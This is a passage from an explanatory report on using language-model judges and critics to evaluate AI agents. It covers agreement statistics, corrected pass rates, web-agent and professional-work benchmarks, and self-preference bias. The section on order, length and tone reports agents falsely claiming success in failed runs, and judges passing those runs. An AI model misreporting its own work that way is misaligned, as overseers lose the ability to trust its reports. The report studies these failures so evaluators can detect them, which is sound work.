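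The gain depended heavily on the task. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by less than two on databases, perhaps because a transcript of database commands already shows most of what happened. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks of preferences between answers. Such benchmarks often include all the evidence in the text, so a judge has less to find.

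Providing the environment is the most demanding part. The evaluator must be able to restore the agent's final state, and should give each judge its own copy so that one judge's clicks don't alter what another sees. Shi and colleagues used a separate cloud machine for each office task and excluded tasks whose final state they couldn't reproduce. Allowing more steps improved the verdicts, especially when the limit was low, but each step takes time and tokens. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium effort and 73.8 with high.

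A judge can be complicated without gathering new evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested WebJudge, which lists the key points of a task, rates every screenshot in a separate call and then decides, without ever interacting with the phone. It used 20 times as many tokens as a simple judge with the same model and was 3.1 points less accurate. The extra tokens are easier to justify when the judge can gather evidence that the transcript doesn't contain.

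### Critics and the choice among attempts

A critic names faults in an output or predicts whether it will succeed, so that someone can improve it or pick the best attempt. An early example was CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code from ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into the code and described them as a reviewer would, which gave OpenAI known faults for training and testing. CriticGPT helped reviewers find more bugs, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

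CriticGPT wrote comments for people to read, while the critic from OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, produces scores that a program can use to choose between runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained the critic on records of people working with agents. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each lasting from a user's request until the agent finished.

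Few of these segments have a known outcome. The researchers preferred to measure code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remained in the code the project finally accepted, but they could calculate it for only 4% of segments. To learn from the rest, they defined 24 features that a reader can recognise in the record. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reply, including its mood and whether the user asks to undo the work. Two concern technical failures such as a network outage.

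OpenAI's o3 marked these features in every segment without seeing the outcome. Wang and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, to predict the features and, where they knew the outcome, whether all the code had survived. They also trained it on 4,238 benchmark runs. The trained critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

The features predict success much better on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, runs that o3 marked as insufficiently tested succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In real conversations, the difference was about one point, but conversations with a request to undo work succeeded 13 points less often. Either many of the features matter little to users, or merged code and surviving code are too noisy as measures of success to show that they matter.

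To test the critic, Wang and colleagues took eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the critic's first choice passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A critic trained on outcomes without the features scored 63.6%, and one trained only on benchmark runs scored 45.6%, worse than a random choice.

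The gain over the whole benchmark is smaller, from 73.2% to 77.8%, because no choice can change the result when all eight attempts pass or all fail. Much of the gain may also come from telling the two models apart. Choosing among four attempts gained nearly 15 points when the set mixed both models, but only 3.9 when all the attempts came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all came from Opus. A firm that runs the same agent several times should expect gains closer to the lower figures. The features still made the critic more dependable, since the version without them did 8.1 points worse than chance on Opus's attempts.

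The critic can also reduce the number of attempts by accepting the first one that scores above 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that this took an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight and gained 17.7 points over random choice. That gain is hard to interpret, because the critic trained only on benchmark runs also gained 12.9 points this way, even though it did worse than random choice when picking from eight attempts.

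The critic's score is a weak guide to whether a single attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench, a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing run only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If an agent has updated the invoicing program eight times, a programmer can use the critic's scores to decide which version to read first, but a high score alone isn't a good reason to install a version.

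## Testing the judge against people

A model judge can follow its instructions, give sensible reasons and still pass work that an expert would send back. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator needs experts to mark some of the same outputs. Anthropic recommends doing this frequently for agents that write research reports. It also describes how Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, moved from manual grading to model judges but still periodically checks them against people.

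### Labelling a sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the work the judge will mark, because agreement depends on which cases are sampled. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of search filters, compared its automated grader with people on two sets of answers. The grader and the people agreed on 92 of 99 comparisons (92.9%) in a random sample, but on 106 of 120 (88.3%) in a fuller set that went beyond that sample.

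The experts should work separately at first, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which agent produced the work. Asking them to approve the judge's marks is a much weaker test, because people evidently accept many marks that they wouldn't have given. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), reviewers rated 96% of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable. But when people scored the answers themselves, only 40% of their scores were within ten percentage points of the judge's.

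At least two experts should label part of the sample, since their agreement is the standard for the judge. In the business study, two human scores were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, so the judge's 40% is better than it first appears. If experts disagree often, the evaluator should examine the criterion before concluding that the judge is at fault. The experts can then discuss the disputed cases and settle on final labels. The evaluator should still report how well their first labels agreed, because the discussion accounts for some of the later agreement.

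### Agreement, kappa and the two kinds of error

Suppose the firm in the invoicing example has 100 customer notes from test runs. An experienced support worker at the firm decides whether a customer with no interest in tax would understand each note, and the judge marks the same notes. The numbers are invented.

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 45 | 15 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 35 |

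Agreement is the share of notes on which the two verdicts match, (45 + 35) / 100 = 80%. Some of this would happen by luck. The judge passes 60% of the notes and the human 50%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the notes and both would fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. They would agree half the time without either having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

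A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the work is good. If 95 of the 100 notes were good, a judge that passed everything would have 95% agreement and a kappa of 0. Kappa also changes with the share of good work, so kappas from very different samples aren't directly comparable.

Neither figure shows whether the judge more often passes bad notes or fails good ones, so the firm needs two more rates. The judge passed 45 of the 50 good notes, or 90% (sensitivity), and failed 35 of the 50 bad ones, or 70% (specificity), which makes it lenient. A strict judge that passed 70% of good notes and failed 90% of bad ones would have the same agreement and kappa, but the firm would probably prefer the strict judge if the notes went to customers without further review.

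### Correcting a judged pass rate

The firm now has the judge mark a new batch of notes, and it passes 72% of them. Some of those passes are false, and the judge has also failed some good notes. Let *p* be the share the judge passes, θ the true share of good notes, *q*₁ the rate at which the judge passes good notes and *q*₀ the rate at which it fails bad ones. Then

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

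and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 70%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using these two rates to correct the judge's raw pass rate, which most evaluations report uncorrected.

The correction is only two points here because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out, which depends on how much of the work is good. In the first sample, the same judge passed 60% of the notes when only 50% were good. If 90% were good, it would pass 84%. An agent that improved from 50% to 90% would appear to gain 24 points instead of 40. The judge multiplies every true difference by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here, so an uncorrected score can hide real progress.

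The correction becomes less reliable as the same factor approaches zero. If a judge passes 60% of good work and fails 50% of bad work, the factor is 0.1, and an error of one point in the judged pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. At zero, the judge passes good and bad work equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate. The correction can also give an impossible result. With the firm's original judge, a judged pass rate of 95% would give 108%, which means either that there was chance variation in the samples or that the judge's error rates have changed.

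The judge's error rates can easily change, for instance when another agent writes the notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without a good reason. Suppose agent B writes so fluently that the judge fails only 50% of its bad notes. A judged pass rate of 72% would then mean that 55% of B's notes are good, whereas for the firm's original agent it would mean that 70% are good. The paper recommends comparing *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 between models. A large difference strongly suggests that they can't share a correction. The paper also cautions that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

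The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. If the new batch contains 500 notes, a 95% interval for the raw pass rate runs from about 68% to 76%. But the judge's error rates come from only 50 good and 50 bad notes, and the interval has to allow for that as well. A standard approximation for the squared standard error is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

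where *n* is the size of the new batch and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad notes in the labelled sample. This gives a standard error of 6.8 points and an interval from about 57% to 83%.

Having the judge mark thousands more notes would only shrink the margin from 13 points to about 12. Having people label 400 notes instead of 100, with the same balance of good and bad, would shrink it to about 9. A published score should therefore come with the size of the labelled sample, the judge's two error rates and a statement of which uncertainties the interval covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* lists all three in its checklist.

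### Judges of web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four models that used web browsers to shop, post on forums and update workplace records. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agents' written reasoning. A second person also labelled a subset of the runs, and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

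The researchers ranked judges mainly by precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that had succeeded. In the invented table above, precision is 45/60, or 75%. The most precise judge they tested, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs.

A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, because the judge has more chances to give a false pass when most runs fail. If about a quarter of the runs were successful, roughly the average of the success rates that Lù and colleagues list, the GPT-4o judge must have correctly rejected about 88% of the bad runs, which is better than its precision suggests. But if a developer trained an agent on the runs that the judge passed, three in ten of the examples would still be bad.

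The benchmarks' own automatic checks made the opposite error. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence that gives the same answer.

On WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites, the three methods gave these success rates:

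| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated all four agents and the automatic checks underrated them, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, even though the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. The judge's error was about 5 points for Llama 3.3 and 19 for Qwen2.5-VL. Correcting all four scores with one shared error rate would have changed the scores but not their order, leaving Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

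Many of the judge's mistakes came from missing a detail. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. More information didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge was 64.5% when it saw a screenshot of the final page, and fell to 62.1% when it also had a text outline of the page. Only about 7% of the same judge's warnings about harmful side effects were correct.

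All these judges date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. It is more worrying that a judge's error can vary so much between agents, because an evaluator wouldn't notice this without labels for each agent.

### Judges of professional work

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work from many occupations, has experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or other product with one by a human professional. Each assessment took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

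The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because random choices would already agree about half the time. The grader beat that by roughly 16 points and the experts by 21. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. However, the experts' own verdicts aren't very firm. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

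Experts agree far more when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026) tests agents on complete professional tasks, and it had people and a judge decide whether the work met individual criteria. Two people agreed 99.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time, which the paper describes as 96.4% of the human level. However, the judge disagreed with a person 19 times as often as two people disagreed with each other (3.8% of criteria versus 0.2%). On a task with 30 criteria, the judge would disagree with a person about once per run.

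In *MKA*, the judge wrongly failed some interactive products because it read the code without running it. Other errors came from requiring exact wording when experts accepted an equivalent. Both kinds of error can be fixed. But even perfect agreement with experts on the criteria wouldn't show that the criteria cover everything that makes the work good. The experts in GDPval had to decide for themselves what that included.

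A judge can also match the average opinion of people who disagree with one another. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), human graders of answers about German tax law differed substantially on individual statements, but the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with their average (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the average put about 86% of pairs of statements in the same order. The result comes from only 59 statements.

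Rank correlation can't detect leniency, because adding ten points to every score leaves the order unchanged. The judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* gave scores that averaged 6.4 points higher than people's. A firm could still use such a judge to tell which of two agents is better if it were equally lenient to both, but a firm with a pass mark could end up accepting an agent that people would have failed.

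### Judges of research proposals

Experts have even more trouble agreeing about research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

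Working alone, the researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. It was only 59% for preferences held with strong confidence before the discussion, and 49% after the discussion when preferences of any confidence were included. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the discussions seem to have added something beyond averaging.

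They may have helped by correcting simple mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Other causes are harder to remove, such as different expectations about how AI systems will behave (23%) and different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%).

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. This is an estimate because most pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different raters.

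The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the label 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and the other 18 models were indistinguishable from chance. Uncertain labels explain only part of the disagreement, because Fable 5 matched just 64% of the 63 labels that other researchers clearly supported. More reasoning helped, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

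One cause was that the models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question they were written for, even though the instructions asked them not to. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. An evaluator who tells a judge to ignore something should check that it does. The simplest way to make sure is to leave the information out of the prompt.

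Newer models weren't consistently better in Baig and colleagues' test. Claude Opus 5, the latest release they tried, scored 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. A score well below chance would mean that a model consistently prefers different qualities than the researchers do, but with so few pairs, only a score under about 40% would rule out bad luck.

The researchers' preferences are a debatable standard. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, or that the models had enough to work with. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring research decisions by their results. A model designs experiments on one of eight research problems, another agent carries them out, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match an expert's result. Claude Opus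 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Planning experiments and predicting colleagues' preferences are different skills, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a poor score on TASTE doesn't prove poor research judgment in general. When the work eventually produces a measurable result, it is better to test a judge against that result than against an early opinion.

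### Order, length, tone and repeated verdicts

Comparing a judge with experts shows how often it is wrong but not always why. Some common causes are easy to test for by changing one feature of the output or the prompt and having the judge mark it again. (Self-preference bias needs more elaborate tests.)

A judge's verdict may change when two outputs are swapped because the judge favors one position, or because its verdicts vary even when the prompt stays the same. Baig and colleagues measured both effects by tracking the probability a model gave to one proposal being better. Qwen3.7-Max's probability moved by an average of 25 points when they swapped the proposals and 16 when they repeated the same prompt, so position had a clear effect of its own. Fable 5's moved by an average of 4 points in both cases. To find which position a judge favors, an evaluator can run every pair in both orders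 and count how often the first output wins. With no position bias, it should win half the time.

Models whose judgments changed more when the order of the proposals was swapped tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the benchmark averages the two orders. Averaging removes a constant preference for the proposal shown first, but it doesn't make an inconsistent judge better at telling good proposals from bad.

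Length bias is harder to isolate, because a longer note may be better. The evaluator can show the judge and the experts the same pairs of notes and compare how often each picks the longer one. If the judge picks it 70% of the time and the experts 55% (invented numbers), the judge probably favors longer notes too much. A more direct test is to pad a note by restating its points. If a person confirms that the padded version is no better, any rise in its score is length bias.

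Requiring all outputs to be about the same length avoids the problem, but it can affect their content. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues compared human and AI proposals of roughly 500 words each, written in a similar style. They suspected that the style limits had unfairly favored the AI proposals by restricting which ideas would fit, although excluding the affected proposals didn't change the result.

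An agent's confident statements can mislead a judge too. In one of Lù and colleagues' runs, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted the description. These two cases don't show how often judges are misled, but agents claim success in many of their failed runs, so judges will encounter such claims regularly.

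To test for this, the evaluator can take runs known to have failed and either delete the agent's claims of success or replace them with a sentence expressing doubt. If the judge then passes fewer of these runs, it was relying on the claims. The evaluator can test the customer notes in the same way. A note with the wrong date should fail whether it says the new rate "will" or "should" apply from 1 August.

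The evaluator can measure how much a judge's verdicts vary by having it mark a sample several times with the same prompt and counting the changes. Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result steadier. If a judge passes a particular note on 80% of readings, the majority of three independent readings will pass it about 90% of the time. This helps if the note is good, but makes a false pass more likely if it is bad. The firm should therefore decide how many readings to use before comparing the judge with its staff, so that it measures the error rates of the procedure it will actually use.

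## Measuring whether a judge favours its own work

A firm may use the same model to do the work and to judge it, or compare several agents using a judge built on the same model as one of them. Self-preference bias is such a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. Suppose a judge compares its own customer notes with another model's and picks its own 70% of the time. This alone doesn't establish bias, because its notes may be better. If it marks the notes one at a time and passes 90% of its own, it may be just as lenient with other models' notes. And if the notes depend on a point of tax law that the model gets wrong, it may miss the mistake in other models' notes as well as its own.

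Raw scores can't separate these explanations. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists the average scores that ten recent judges gave to their own work and to other work. GPT-5.5 gave its own work 5.78 and other work 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and other work 4.35. These gaps aren't enough to show opposite biases, because the study reports that apparent self-preference disappears under control. A gap near zero doesn't show that a judge is unbiased either. Llama 4 Maverick's gap was only 0.04, but it put at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores, so it barely distinguished between any of the outputs.

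### Comparing verdicts with known answers

The simplest way to control for the quality of the answers is to use tasks with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Each pair contained the judge's own answer and one from a fixed set of seven other models. The judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

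The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. Two more measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. The legitimate share is how often the judge's own answer is correct when the judge picks it. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of comparisons. About 97% of its votes for itself were legitimate, but when its answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. For example, suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model's answer is right 960 times and it picks 920 of those answers, while its answer is wrong 40 times and it picks 34 of those. Then 920 of its 954 votes for itself (96%) are legitimate,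 but it has also picked 85% of its wrong answers.

The other judges followed a similar pattern. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. They picked their own answers more often and were mostly right to do so. But in mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions, they were also more likely to pick their own answers when those were wrong.

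Qwen2.5-72B's 86% propensity to pick its own wrong answers still doesn't establish self-preference, because it might have picked anyone else's wrong answers to those problems just as often. Hong found at Epoch AI that models preferred their own output to better human work, but they too might have preferred similar output from another source.

### Using outside judges as the standard

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined vote of three outside models instead. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that the outside judges award to it. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it awarded itself 52.3% of the comparisons, while the outside judges awarded it 54.5%. Although it voted for itself more than half the time, it was, if anything,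 slightly too hard on its own work.

The outside judges are an imperfect standard. In a check on 100 pairs, they picked the same winner as people in only 74, a kappa of about 0.43, even though they gave one model a similar win rate (66%, against 63% from people). Small DBG scores are also hard to tell from chance. With 500 comparisons, if a judge and the outside judges disagree on one pair in five, the score's standard error is about two points.

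Larger models appeared much fairer by this measure. Against the same opponent, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion had 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models are more likely to pick their own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that helps to explain the difference:

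bias = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × (1 − *r*),

where *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *w* is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and *r* is how often it does so when that answer is better. The first term is credit the judge's answers didn't earn, and the second is merit the judge failed to recognise.

A judge that picks at random has *w* = *r* = 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − *a*. If its own answers are better in only 8% of comparisons, its bias is 42 points even though it favours no one. The smallest Qwen model seems to have behaved much like this. In the answers and preferences released with *Beyond the Surface*, Roytburg and colleagues found that the model chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse. The apparent improvement with size is therefore largely a difference in how well the models write and judge.

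Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had submitted to a medical search service, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the measure is

D = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

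Because rank 1 is the best, a positive D means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Ranking removes the effect of general leniency, since a judge can't move one answer up without moving another down.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias remained when the judges received no scoring criteria, and shrank by only 0.09 places when they were told who had written each answer. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

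The outside judges have the same bias, which inflates D slightly because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If all eight judges are equally biased, a D of 1.22 means that each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places. A more serious limitation is that a model that gets a medical fact wrong will probably include the error in its answer and then fail to detect it when judging. D would then be positive even if the model would miss the same error in any other answer.

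### Comparing false passes on own and other work

When the judge marks outputs one at a time, the evaluator can allow for general leniency by comparing two false-pass rates. Pombal and colleagues use

ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs).

Suppose the judge in the invoicing example passes 30% of its own bad notes and 20% of bad notes by unrelated models (invented numbers), giving a ratio of 1.5. A judge that passed 60% of everyone's bad notes would be poor, but its ratio would be 1. Pombal and colleagues leave other models from the judge's family out of the denominator because the judge might favour those too.

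The researchers tested 12 judges on three benchmarks. In IFEval, a program can check every criterion, such as an instruction to use no commas. In LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a program and decides whether it would pass a particular test, and the researchers can check that decision by running the program. HealthBench's medical criteria have no such ground truth, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. The table gives the ratios for six of the 12 judges.

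| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but the difference is statistically significant for only two judges, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5's ratio is the highest, but it comes from seven false passes on 32 failed criteria, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

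On HealthBench, the standard may be biased because the five judges whose votes set it include one from each model family. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, they also found that GPT-5 added 4.6 points out of 100 to its own overall score, and the small Gemma 3 4B added 10.9.

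### Why GPT-5's ratio was 20

A ratio can become very large when its denominator is small. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed almost the same share of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.7.

| Judge | False passes on own work | False passes on unrelated work | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
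| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 | 11 points |

GPT-5's ratio is so high in large part because it was by far the best judge of other models' code. If it had missed 3.8% of their failures instead of 1.9%, the ratio would have been 10. The small denominator exaggerates the effect but does not account for all of it, because the difference of 36 points between the two rates is still the largest of the three. Evaluators should report both rates along with the ratio.

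The 95% interval for the ratio, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests. A single bug can make one program fail many tests, and GPT-5 is likely to judge those tests similarly.

GPT-5's bugs may also be harder to find than those of weaker models. The results from a panel of five judges, one per family, support this. When the panel decided by majority vote, it wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. A majority needs three votes, so at least two judges other than GPT-5 must have made each of these mistakes. The panel's corresponding figures for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick were below 0.5, which suggests that their bugs were easier to see. (The panel also reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on this benchmark, from 1.78 to 1.29, but none of its effects on IFEval was individually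 significant.)

To control for test difficulty, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. The intervals are wide, from about 3 to 39 across these comparisons, but all are well above 1.

But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may misread a problem when writing code and misread it the same way when judging, so its own code looks correct. A program that fails because of an ordinary slip would look wrong, and so might a program that correctly solves the actual problem. The ratio would then be high even if GPT-5 did not favour its own code as such.

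### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, test this kind of explanation directly. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. Then they replace that answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. For a question *x*, the excess is

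Δ(*x*) = *s*(own wrong answer, correct answer) − *s*(third model's wrong answer, correct answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets. If several other models also got the question wrong, the second term is the average over their answers. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means worse than the answer it competes with. The final measure is the mean of Δ over all such questions, and a paired *t*-test shows whether it is above zero.

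Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers to the same questions 54% of the time (invented numbers). An ordinary measurement of self-preference would give 60%, but only six points of that depend on whose answer it is. The difficulty of the questions accounts for the other 54 points, or 90% of the measured rate.

The researchers added this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues and Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, with a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, it reduced the measured effect by 89.6%, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Some judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%, but capping those reductions at 100% would lower the average only to roughly 85%.

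The Qwen2.5 models follow a pattern that isn't visible in the average. The table shows how often each model voted for its own inferior answer, and by how much that rate exceeded the control. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Parameters | AlpacaEval: votes for own | AlpacaEval: excess | MMLU: votes for own | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
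| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 | – | – |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 3.3 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72 billion | – | – | 62.0% | 19.3 |

On AlpacaEval, larger models vote for their own inferior answers less often, but their excess is higher. The smallest models looked the most biased because they were guessing, and a larger model that looked fairer favoured its own answers more. Results in mathematics and programming are less regular, but the largest Qwen model again had the highest excess of its family in both. Its excess in mathematics was 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers.

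The control depends on the two wrong answers being equally bad, which is easier to ensure when answers are simply right or wrong. With news summaries, GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more often than for its own. Those summaries came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than GPT-4's even though they also lost to the reference summary. For open-ended tasks, models also decided which answer was inferior.

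Roytburg and colleagues checked the match by using only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the judge could prefer its own answer only for its reasoning or wording. Averaged over mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, the excess was close to zero or negative for most judges, but it was between 8 and 13 points for Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. These three results are the study's best evidence that some judges favour their own version of an answer and don't merely repeat their own mistakes.

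### What the control refutes and what it leaves standing

The control shows that a model can often vote for its own wrong answers without favouring them because they are its own. It also undermines rankings of models by raw bias, since the order changes substantially after the correction. It doesn't show that self-preference is absent, and Roytburg and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for current judges. Most of the models tested were from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and the excess was often larger in the more capable ones. GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench are consistent with this, since it favoured its own code even on tests that the other model also failed, but they aren't directly comparable because that experiment used separate verdicts and didn't match the mistakes.

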